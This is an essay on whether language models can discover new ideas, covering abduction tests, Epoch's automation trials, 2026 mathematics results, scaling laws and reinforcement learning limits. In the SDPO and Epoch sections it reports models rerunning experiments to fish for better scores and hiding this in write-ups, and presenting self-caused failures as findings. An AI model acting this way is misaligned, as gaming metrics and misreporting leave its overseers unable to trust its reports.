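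Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory from Einstein's assumptions of 1915. It might also have caught the error that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had almost the right equations, but gave them up because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. A model would still have to be given the equivalence principle. Zahavy believes that Einstein reached it by comparing an imagined sensation with a remembered one, and that language models lack this step from experience to axioms. He proposes combining language models with world models that an agent can act in, for example by cutting the elevator's cable to see what happens. He limits the proposal to the physical sciences, because mathematicians do not study the material world.

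### Problems with the argument

In 1907, Newton's theory of gravity had a serious problem that physicists could find without astronomical observations. In the theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but special relativity, which Einstein had published two years earlier, does not allow any influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy describes a conflict of this kind, between action at a distance and the newer field theories, as Einstein's motive. He also accepts that an AI system could plausibly find such a conflict in the scientific literature, much as it would find a bug in code.

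A contradiction between two theories is an error signal, even though it does not show up in the training loss. A trained model can also work on a problem without any change to its weights, as GPT-6 Astra did with the ARC games. Zahavy replies that finding an inconsistency is different from fixing it. That is true, but if the difficulty is in fixing it, a missing error signal can't be why models would fail. The measurements also played some part, since Einstein wrote to Conrad Habicht in December 1907 that he hoped a new theory of gravitation would explain Mercury's orbit.

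The objection to compression seems to rest on confusing the goal with the method of searching for it. General relativity predicts Mercury's orbit without an adjustable number, so it may well give the shorter total description. But Einstein's drafts were longer than Newton's theory and hardly more accurate. A program that accepts only improvements would stop at Newton's theory plus Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, while one that can temporarily accept a worse theory might get further.

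It is also doubtful that the equivalence principle requires a body. Anyone who has taken an elevator has felt heavier as it started to rise, so the sensation was common, while few people understood the conflict in physics. The thought experiment also works on paper. If the physicist lets go of a hammer at height $h$, the floor of the accelerating elevator reaches it after

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

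and a hammer dropped from the same height on Earth takes exactly as long. The hammer's mass does not appear in either calculation. Current language models know enough school physics to derive both results. The hard part is to suspect that the match is more than a coincidence, and Zahavy doesn't show why one needs sensations for that. He quotes Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but the activations inside a language model are not words either.

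General relativity is also only one case, and Zahavy chose it because so little data pointed to it. Quantum theory, by contrast, began when existing physics failed to explain measurements of the light from hot objects and Max Planck tried to fit them. If the limit applies only to discoveries like general relativity, nearly all scientists share it, and it has little bearing on whether a system has the breadth of an ordinary person.

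### Tests of abduction

Zahavy's paper contains no experiments, but other researchers have tested abduction on a smaller scale. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduced a test called Elenchos. A model receives a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a minimal notation for computing with functions), and a second version whose rules may have changed. The model has to work out whether any rules changed and, if so, which ones.

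A simpler example is a faulty calculator that gives 2 + 3 = 5 but 4 + 4 = 9. It might add one whenever the two numbers are equal, or whenever the sum is above seven. Trying 1 + 1 would distinguish between these rules, but someone has to think of them first.

Models often noticed that a system had changed but struggled to work out how. When several changes interacted, models frequently found only some of them. More reasoning helped only modestly, though Steiglechner and colleagues describe that result as preliminary. Earlier work is consistent with these results. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models generally did worse at abduction than at deduction, and a survey, *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), concluded that abductive reasoning in language models was still at an early stage.

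All three works appeared before GPT-6 Astra. Newer models do better on at least one test from physical science, which Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in his newsletter. An agent gets a sample of an unknown material, a simulator of how heat flows through it and the results of one experiment, and can run up to four more. It has to report properties such as the sample's conductivity. In some runs the simulator leaves out something real about the sample, such as a glued joint or heat loss through its sides, and nobody tells the agent. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable in these runs at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models recovered from these omissions only at their highest reasoning settings, so extra reasoning can matter more than the Elenchos results suggest.

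This is useful scientific work, and it involves recognising that one's own model of a situation is wrong. But an engineer could list glue and heat loss as possible causes in advance, so the test covers the doctor's kind of abduction, which Zahavy already accepts that language models can do.

### Inventing what a model has not read about

A direct test of Zahavy's claim would be to train a model only on text from before 1907 and see whether it arrives at the equivalence principle. Existing models trained on old text are poorly suited to this. A project based at the University of Zurich trained a family of models called Ranke-4B, mainly for historians, on about 80 billion tokens of historical text. That is about half a percent of the 15 trillion tokens that a modern model may train on, and the earliest cut-off date is 1913, six years too late. If such a small model failed the test, it would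 mean little, since the model would probably also fail at much easier physics. A success would be suspicious if the training text contained a modern footnote, or if the prompt contained a hint that only someone who knew the answer would give.

When a discovery is recent, researchers can test whether a full-sized model only slightly older than the idea can find it independently. Epoch AI, a research group, did this with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access.

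Neither model's method came close to SDPO. Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After Epoch allowed for the slowdown and excluded out-of-scope improvements, 15% remained, and that remaining gain seems to have come from copying known methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its final write-up.

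Owen and Bye also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO without naming it, but did not match the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several bad results. If models struggle to carry out an idea from their training data, the failures of Sol and Fable 5 can't all be due to a lack of ideas. The comparison is also rather hard on the models, because Epoch chose a human method that had worked, and most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have found it either.

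Models do much better when they can improve a result through small changes and measure each one. Prime Intellect had agents work on a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting method took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in about nine days, closing 82% of the gap. But no agent in the contest produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones. Anthropic similarly thinks Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

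The same model that gained nothing in Epoch's test closed most of the gap to a human record by combining known techniques. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that models can yet invent machine learning methods as good as the best human ones. However, the evidence covers only a few tasks, and the models whose training data did not include SDPO are no longer the newest.

### The mathematics of 2026

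The strongest evidence that language models can discover ideas that are not in their data comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or substantial progress on 372 problems. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made substantial progress on roughly one in eleven. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

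A single prompt does not rule out human help. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) points out that expertise can also go into choosing the problems, training the model and verifying the solutions. But these were open problems, so the model could not have copied the solutions from its training text. It is harder to establish how many of them required a new idea. In *This is normal bad work*, the mathematician Huiberts (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which are well known, and that OpenAI's papers do not attribute their ideas properly. Mathematicians know more about where the ideas came from for some of the year's other results.

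**Elliptic curves** have equations such as $y^2=x^3+ax+b$. Some pass through infinitely many points whose coordinates are both fractions, and a curve's rank is roughly the number of independent points needed to generate all of them. Mathematicians look for curves of high rank by slicing up surfaces, which Quanta Magazine compares to slicing a flat plane into infinitely many lines. In 2006 Noam Elkies sliced a K3 surface, a more complicated kind of surface, and found a curve of rank at least 28. The previous record was 24.

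The next record, in 2024, came from the same surface Elkies had used. According to the Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024), the surface's slices generally have 17 independent points, and a computer search found 12 more on one of them, for a rank of at least 29. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude then beat that record within days, and Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* gives the new ranks as 30 and 31. People had taken 18 years to raise the record from 28 to 29, and they did it by searching a known surface, so a higher rank is not by itself a sign of a new concept.

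**Fluids.** Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations of fluid flow allow a smooth flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. In September, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with significant help from AI, proved that blowup can occur in several of these equations when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026), a Fields medallist, explained that they had extended an approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. This approach builds a flow by adding smaller and smaller ripples, and the existing flow amplifies each new ripple until that ripple dominates.

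In November they proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, can blow up without any outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao wrote that this proof followed one of the expected routes. The proof starts from an approximate solution, found by computer, that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. Both proofs are major results, but in each case people had already worked out the general strategy.

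**The Riemann hypothesis.** In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function

$$\zeta(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^{s}}$$

which mathematicians can extend from the values of $s$ where the sum is finite to all complex numbers except 1. He conjectured that apart from the zeros at the negative even numbers, all its zeros have real part 1/2. This puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. In March 2026 Tao told Patel that a proof would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

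Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He and Claude had written it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Both therefore probably deserve credit for the central idea.

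No one yet knows whether the proof contains a new type of mathematics. Tao wrote on the day of the announcement that, from a very early look, it seemed to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a web of conjectures that link number theory to other fields. The neuroscientist Tony Zador mapped the proof's steps automatically in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. He found steps in 12 of 35 fields of mathematics, and 29% of the links between steps joined different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five proofs he compared, two found with AI and three by people. Zador is not a mathematician, and his method assigned steps to fields based on names in the Lean files, so the map is only a rough guide.

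The proof fits the second of Tao's two possibilities, a new connection, better than the first. But Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written version is about 60,000 pages long, and Alpöge himself suspects that most of it is unnecessary. It could contain a new concept that no one has recognised.

### Recombination and new principles

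Combining existing ideas can produce discoveries, as it did with general relativity. Einstein took the mathematics of curved space from work that went back to Riemann, and he wanted a field theory of gravity because Maxwell had one for electromagnetism. Even the equivalence principle connects two familiar things, gravity and acceleration. If new connections between known ideas count as discoveries when people make them, they should also count when a language model makes them or helps to.

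Mathematics and physics differ in whether a new result follows from what people already know. Zador compares proving a theorem to searching a huge tree of possible arguments, since every theorem follows from the axioms. The search may be extremely hard, but it requires no further information about the world. The equivalence principle, by contrast, does not follow from Newton's laws and the measurements available in 1907. Inertial and gravitational mass might have differed in the tenth decimal place, which Eötvös's instruments could not measure. Einstein had to guess, and someone then had to check the guess against nature. A computer can reject a wrong proof in minutes or hours, while the first good measurement of starlight bending near the Sun came in 1919, four years after Einstein finished general relativity.

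The claim that language models can't produce anything beyond their training data is therefore false in mathematics. A narrower claim, that they can't create new mathematical concepts, remains open at least until mathematicians have understood the Riemann proof. The proofs don't refute Zahavy's claim, which is about the physical sciences, because none of them contains a new principle about nature. His argument plausibly explains why finding such a principle may be harder for models than proving theorems, but it doesn't show that they can't find one. The difficulty probably comes more from the lack of quick checks than from the lack of a body.

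Physicists now face a conflict much like the one Einstein faced. General relativity and quantum theory each fit almost every measurement anyone has made, but nobody knows how to combine them in a single tested theory. If a model proposed a principle for combining them, the answer could not have been in its training data, so researchers would not have to limit that data to old books. They would still need an experiment that could prove the principle wrong.

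## Whether more data, computing power and reinforcement learning remove the limits

Language models went from failing at school arithmetic to proving theorems without much change to their basic design. Developers made them larger, trained them on more text and then added reinforcement learning. If these methods keep producing improvements, a limit that looks fundamental may only reflect the resources developers had at the time.

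### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 along with Chinchilla:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text. The other two terms are the penalties for a model that is too small and for too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so each row of this table costs a hundred times as much as the one above:

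| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Every hundredfold increase in computing power removes about half of the loss left above the floor. Researchers at Epoch AI later found a mistake in the original fit and put the floor nearer 1.82, but the returns still diminish. Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that scaling laws are "mere observations that might not hold forever".

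Even if the law holds, developers can't use it to predict which abilities a model will gain. Loss is an average over all tokens, and an important ability may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model's probability for the right digit rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The model has more or less learned to add, yet its average loss has fallen by only $\ln(9)/1000\approx0.002$. Predicting commas slightly better could reduce the loss as much. Abilities that need many correct steps can also appear abruptly. If a model's accuracy per step improves from 90% to 99%, its chance of getting through 30 steps rises from 4% to 74%.

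Pre-training loss also leaves out everything that happens later, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was answering a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that companies use loss to decide when to slow down. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of his comparisons, which use an index of general capability:

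| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four, but o1 and o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, are more capable. So a slowdown in pre-training doesn't have to slow overall progress if reinforcement learning can keep compensating for it. (The losses are on a different scale from those in the previous table.)

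### How much text is left

The largest model in the first table would need 140 trillion tokens. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate adjusts for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. A model ten times larger than that one would need 1,400 trillion tokens, which is above the top of the range.

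The 2024 paper "Will we run out of data?" estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. It forecast that the largest training runs would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032 if datasets kept growing at the same rate. That was later than the forecast in the paper's 2022 version, which expected good text to run out before 2026. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025. At that growth rate, a dataset would reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2027. This estimate is rough because it rests on two models, some of Qwen3's text was synthetic, and the leading American companies no longer publish the sizes of their datasets.

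Computing power has no comparable ceiling yet. The capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Developers therefore look for ways to get more out of the same text. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on the same amount of new text, and that the benefit of repetition then fades. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained several models on the same data, combined their predictions and penalised large weights much more heavily than usual. They matched ordinary training with about a fifth of the text, though they worked with only 200 million tokens.

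Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text that a model has written. Like longer reasoning, synthetic data can't supply facts that the model never stored. If developers train each new model only on the output of the last one, rare material disappears first and quality falls with each generation. Researchers call this model collapse, and keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents it.

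Synthetic text can still help a model learn the content of the text it rewords. In a test for Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, training ten times on the same encyclopedia-style text gave 23.8% accuracy on short factual questions, while training once on each of ten different rewordings gave 28.9%. Synthetic data helps most where a program can reject the mistakes, as with AlphaProof's hundred million generated proofs. The supply of text therefore limits models less in mathematics and programming than in fields where programs can't check the output.

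### Sutskever and the return to research

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that the field was going back to an age of research, only with much bigger computers. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, because models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

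Sutskever illustrated this with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other does well after only 100 hours. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career later, and he said that models resemble the first, or an even more extreme version. Developers choose reinforcement learning tasks partly with benchmarks in mind, so benchmark scores can overstate a model's general ability.

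Sutskever later clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements but that something important would still be missing. The improvements did continue in 2026, but his claim that something is missing is harder to test. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on the ARC games is some evidence against it, though he was mainly talking about how much training a model needs beforehand. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He is close to LeCun on the need for new ideas, but he didn't say that those ideas must replace language models.

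### One reward after thousands of tokens

Reinforcement learning has a weakness that pre-training lacks. In pre-training, every token is a small test with a known answer. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a program marks the final answer right or wrong. In its simplest form, the training algorithm then changes the weights $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

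$$(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $R$ is the reward, $b$ is the average reward for that problem, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. The same number, $R-b$, multiplies every term. If the answer is right, the algorithm makes all 10,000 tokens more likely, including any blunders that happened not to matter. Only over many attempts do the useful steps stand out.

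If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the result of one attempt carries

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information on average. This is one bit when $p$ is 50%, about 0.08 bits when it is 1%, and nothing at all for a problem the model never solves. By comparison, the model with 70 billion parameters in the first table has a loss of 1.94, or 2.8 bits per token, which comes to 28,000 bits for 10,000 tokens of ordinary text. Most of that is unpredictable detail that the model can't learn, but the part above the floor still amounts to about 3,600 bits.

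Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than training on web text does. Each bit from the reward is more useful, though, because the reward measures exactly what the developer wants to improve, while much of the information in web text concerns things no user will ever ask about.

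### Ord's cost argument

In a second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord tried to estimate how much computation further improvement would take. He started with OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on a mathematics competition. Giving the model 100 times more computation when answering questions raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning therefore needed roughly the square of the increase for the same gain, or 10,000 times more computation instead of 100.

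He then compared both with pre-training. Each full version of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before. Earlier studies suggested that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more computation when the model is used. Matching it through reinforcement learning would take the square of that, or a million times more reinforcement learning.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was affordable at first because it was such a small part of the total training cost. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. If it costs as much as pre-training, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached about that point in 2025. Another million-fold increase would take a million data centres and five years of the world's electricity, so he concluded that this kind of scaling was nearly over.

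His arithmetic is correct, but he takes the slope from one company's charts of one model on one competition, and his numerical comparison with pre-training comes from other systems. The main weakness of his argument is that it assumes a fixed training method. Developers can change the slope by choosing problems of the right difficulty, giving partial credit, or starting with a better base model.

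Progress since then suggests that the method changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its own capability index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, although its estimated start, April 2024, was a few months before the first of them became public. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the index in November 2025, and Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 a year later. That gain did not require a million data centres. Ord may still be right about what would happen if developers only bought more chips.

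### New abilities or better odds

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning teaches a model anything it couldn't already do. They measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Take two invented problems, A and B:

| Model | A, per attempt | B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
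|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on the first try, but it has lost a solution that the base model would eventually have found.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Learning from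 a stronger model's solutions widened that range.

Lucky guesses are a problem for this method. Some of the competition problems have whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems and found at least one sound derivation for most of them, so guessing can't explain the whole effect.

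Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) got a different result by training for longer. In *ProRL*, they trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and code. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics tasks where it was already strong, pass@128 hardly changed or fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

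Later experiments used artificial tasks, where researchers control what the model has seen. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model simple operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two. It then solved combinations of three or more, which it had never practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions did not have this effect. Charlie Zhang and two colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning produced real gains in pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, only when the problems were slightly too hard for the model and pre-training had already covered the basic skills.

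Part of this dispute is about words. A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so in a sense the base model can already produce every proof, but this matters only if a proof is likely enough for someone to find it. Suppose that a solution needs 100 correct choices and the base model makes each one half the time. It will succeed about once in $10^{30}$ attempts, in practice never. If reinforcement learning raises the chance of each correct choice to 99%, the model will succeed 37% of the time. One can call this sharpening, because each correct choice was already fairly likely, but the model can now do something it couldn't do before. Reinforcement learning seems able to build long skills out of short ones, but much less able to teach a short one that the model didn't learn in pre-training.

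### Work that no program can mark

All these experiments used tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Developers can use the checker to supply the reward, filter synthetic data, pick the best of many attempts, and quickly see whether a change in the training method worked. Marcus noticed in early 2025 that companies demonstrated their reasoning models mostly on mathematics and code, and he thought this was because they could generate huge amounts of verified data there. He doubted that the approach would carry over to open-ended problems.

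Games show how fast models can improve when success is unambiguous. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, no model won more than 20% of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of experiments. Each model got its own workspace and Google account and roughly the information a new employee would have. Each model attempted each task once, without help. The staff marked the results against the standards they apply to one another.

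In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style.

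A score of 65% does not mean the models could take over 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it. This standard is strict in one respect, because a new employee can revise a first draft that is sent back. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the average covers only work that models hadn't yet mastered.

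Newer models also fell short. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models on real Epoch tasks for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees. Two of the six, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on Epoch's capability index at the time.

The same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* of a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Epoch's trials are good evidence of a gap, at least at one research organisation, but it is less clear that the gap is growing. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges rate an agent's work on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, as at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor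 Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% at the index's release to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. Some of that increase came from a better harness, but it means that models are also improving quickly at work that no program can mark, though from a much lower starting point than on verifiable tasks.

### Getting more from the same computation

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, whereas Ord's argument and the first table both assume a fixed training method. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the computation needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train now would take about $5\times10^{23}$ in three years. The estimate relies on benchmark scores, so it can't fully separate the effect of better algorithms from that of training data that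 happens to suit the benchmarks.

Kaplan, who also led the 2020 study that made scaling laws famous, now credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and that an Anthropic employee confirmed this includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest models may still have used more. Even so, $10^{26}$ is only slightly higher than the figure in the third row of the first table, so Anthropic evidently improved its models a good deal without moving far down that table.

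This weakens the claim that reaching general intelligence through language models would cost too much, because cost estimates based on today's methods soon go out of date. It also fits Sutskever's view that research matters again, though he meant something more fundamental than cheaper training.

Efficiency does less to extend the supply of text. A method that needs fewer operations may need just as many tokens, so only gains like those of Kim and colleagues, which get more from each token, make the supply last longer. More efficient training also can't lower the loss floor in the scaling law, provide facts missing from the training text, let a model with frozen weights learn from a client, or add steps to a single pass through the network.

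Feedback on open-ended work is an intermediate case. If training needs fewer attempts per skill, developers can afford to have people mark a larger share of them. They can also write detailed marking schemes, like the one Epoch uses, and have a second model apply them. That would make part of the open-ended work close to verifiable, but the trained model could learn to get higher marks without improving the work. Astra's report on its pilot experiment would pass a marking scheme that required a clear main finding. The marker would have to notice that the empty answers came from the token limit to fail the report.

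## Whether the language model is the main mechanism or one component

A grader that catches a language model's mistakes is a separate part of the system, as are the tools, search programs and proof checkers behind many of the best results. These results are weak evidence about language models if the other parts account for most of the success. If the model accounts for most of it, the other parts may be ordinary equipment, like a mathematician's pen and paper.

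### How to tell which part matters most

One test of whether the language model is a system's main mechanism is to remove it and see what fails. This can mislead, because a system may need a part that isn't its main mechanism, as a car needs its battery to start. Another test is to improve one part while keeping the others fixed. If a better model greatly improves the system and a better search program hardly does, the model is probably the main mechanism.

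The parts of a system can also be compared by which one supplies the knowledge (facts and methods), the proposals (candidate answers) and the judgement (deciding which candidates are good). Someone who opens a four-digit padlock by trying every number supplies only proposals, and a random-number generator could do the same. On a hundred-digit padlock, random proposals would be useless. A part that makes proposals therefore deserves more credit the more it improves on random guessing.

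### A model that proposes plans to a checker

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves but are good sources of ideas. In their LLM-Modulo design, the model writes a plan for a problem such as rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time, and critics examine it. Some critics are programs that use a formal description of what each action requires and changes to check whether the plan's actions are possible. Others judge style and can be language models. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The output is a plan that all the correctness critics accept.

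GPT-4 alone solved 35% of the block problems. With a checker's feedback, it solved 82% within 15 rounds. When Kambhampati and colleagues gave it the same kind of problem with misleading names for the actions, it solved one in 600 alone and about 10% with the checker. The new names did not affect the checker, so the drop came from the model's worse guesses.

A simple calculation shows how the two parts depend on each other. If attempts are independent and the checker makes no mistakes, the pass@k formula gives these chances of success within 15 attempts:

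| Success rate alone | With a checker | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.4 points |
| 1% | 14% | 13 points |
| 10% | 79% | 69 points |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 50 points |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 5 points |

A checker is nearly useless to a model that almost never guesses right, and nearly unnecessary for one that almost always does. Removing it can therefore have a large effect in 2024 and a small one in 2026, even on the same problems. (Real attempts are not independent. By this formula, a model that starts at 35% should have reached more than 99%, so GPT-4 must have kept failing on the same problems.)

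GPT-4 could not replace the checker. It did worse on a graph-colouring puzzle, in which linked points must have different colours, when it criticised its own solutions than when it answered once. It failed to recognise correct solutions and replaced them with wrong ones. These experiments predate reasoning models, so they are better evidence about the design than about what current models can do.

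### A model inside an evolutionary search

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves computer programs. The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluation function that scores any program (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The system picks an earlier program from a database, adds a few others as inspiration and prompts a language model to change the code. It then scores the changed program and stores it for later rounds. It outputs the best program it finds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations.

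One of AlphaEvolve's programs found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For 56 years, the best general method had needed 49. AlphaEvolve was also tried on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

Novikov and colleagues removed one part of their system at a time. Results got clearly worse when the model always started from the original program, when its prompt contained no background on the problem, and when they used only a small model. Since every part mattered, these tests don't identify a main mechanism.

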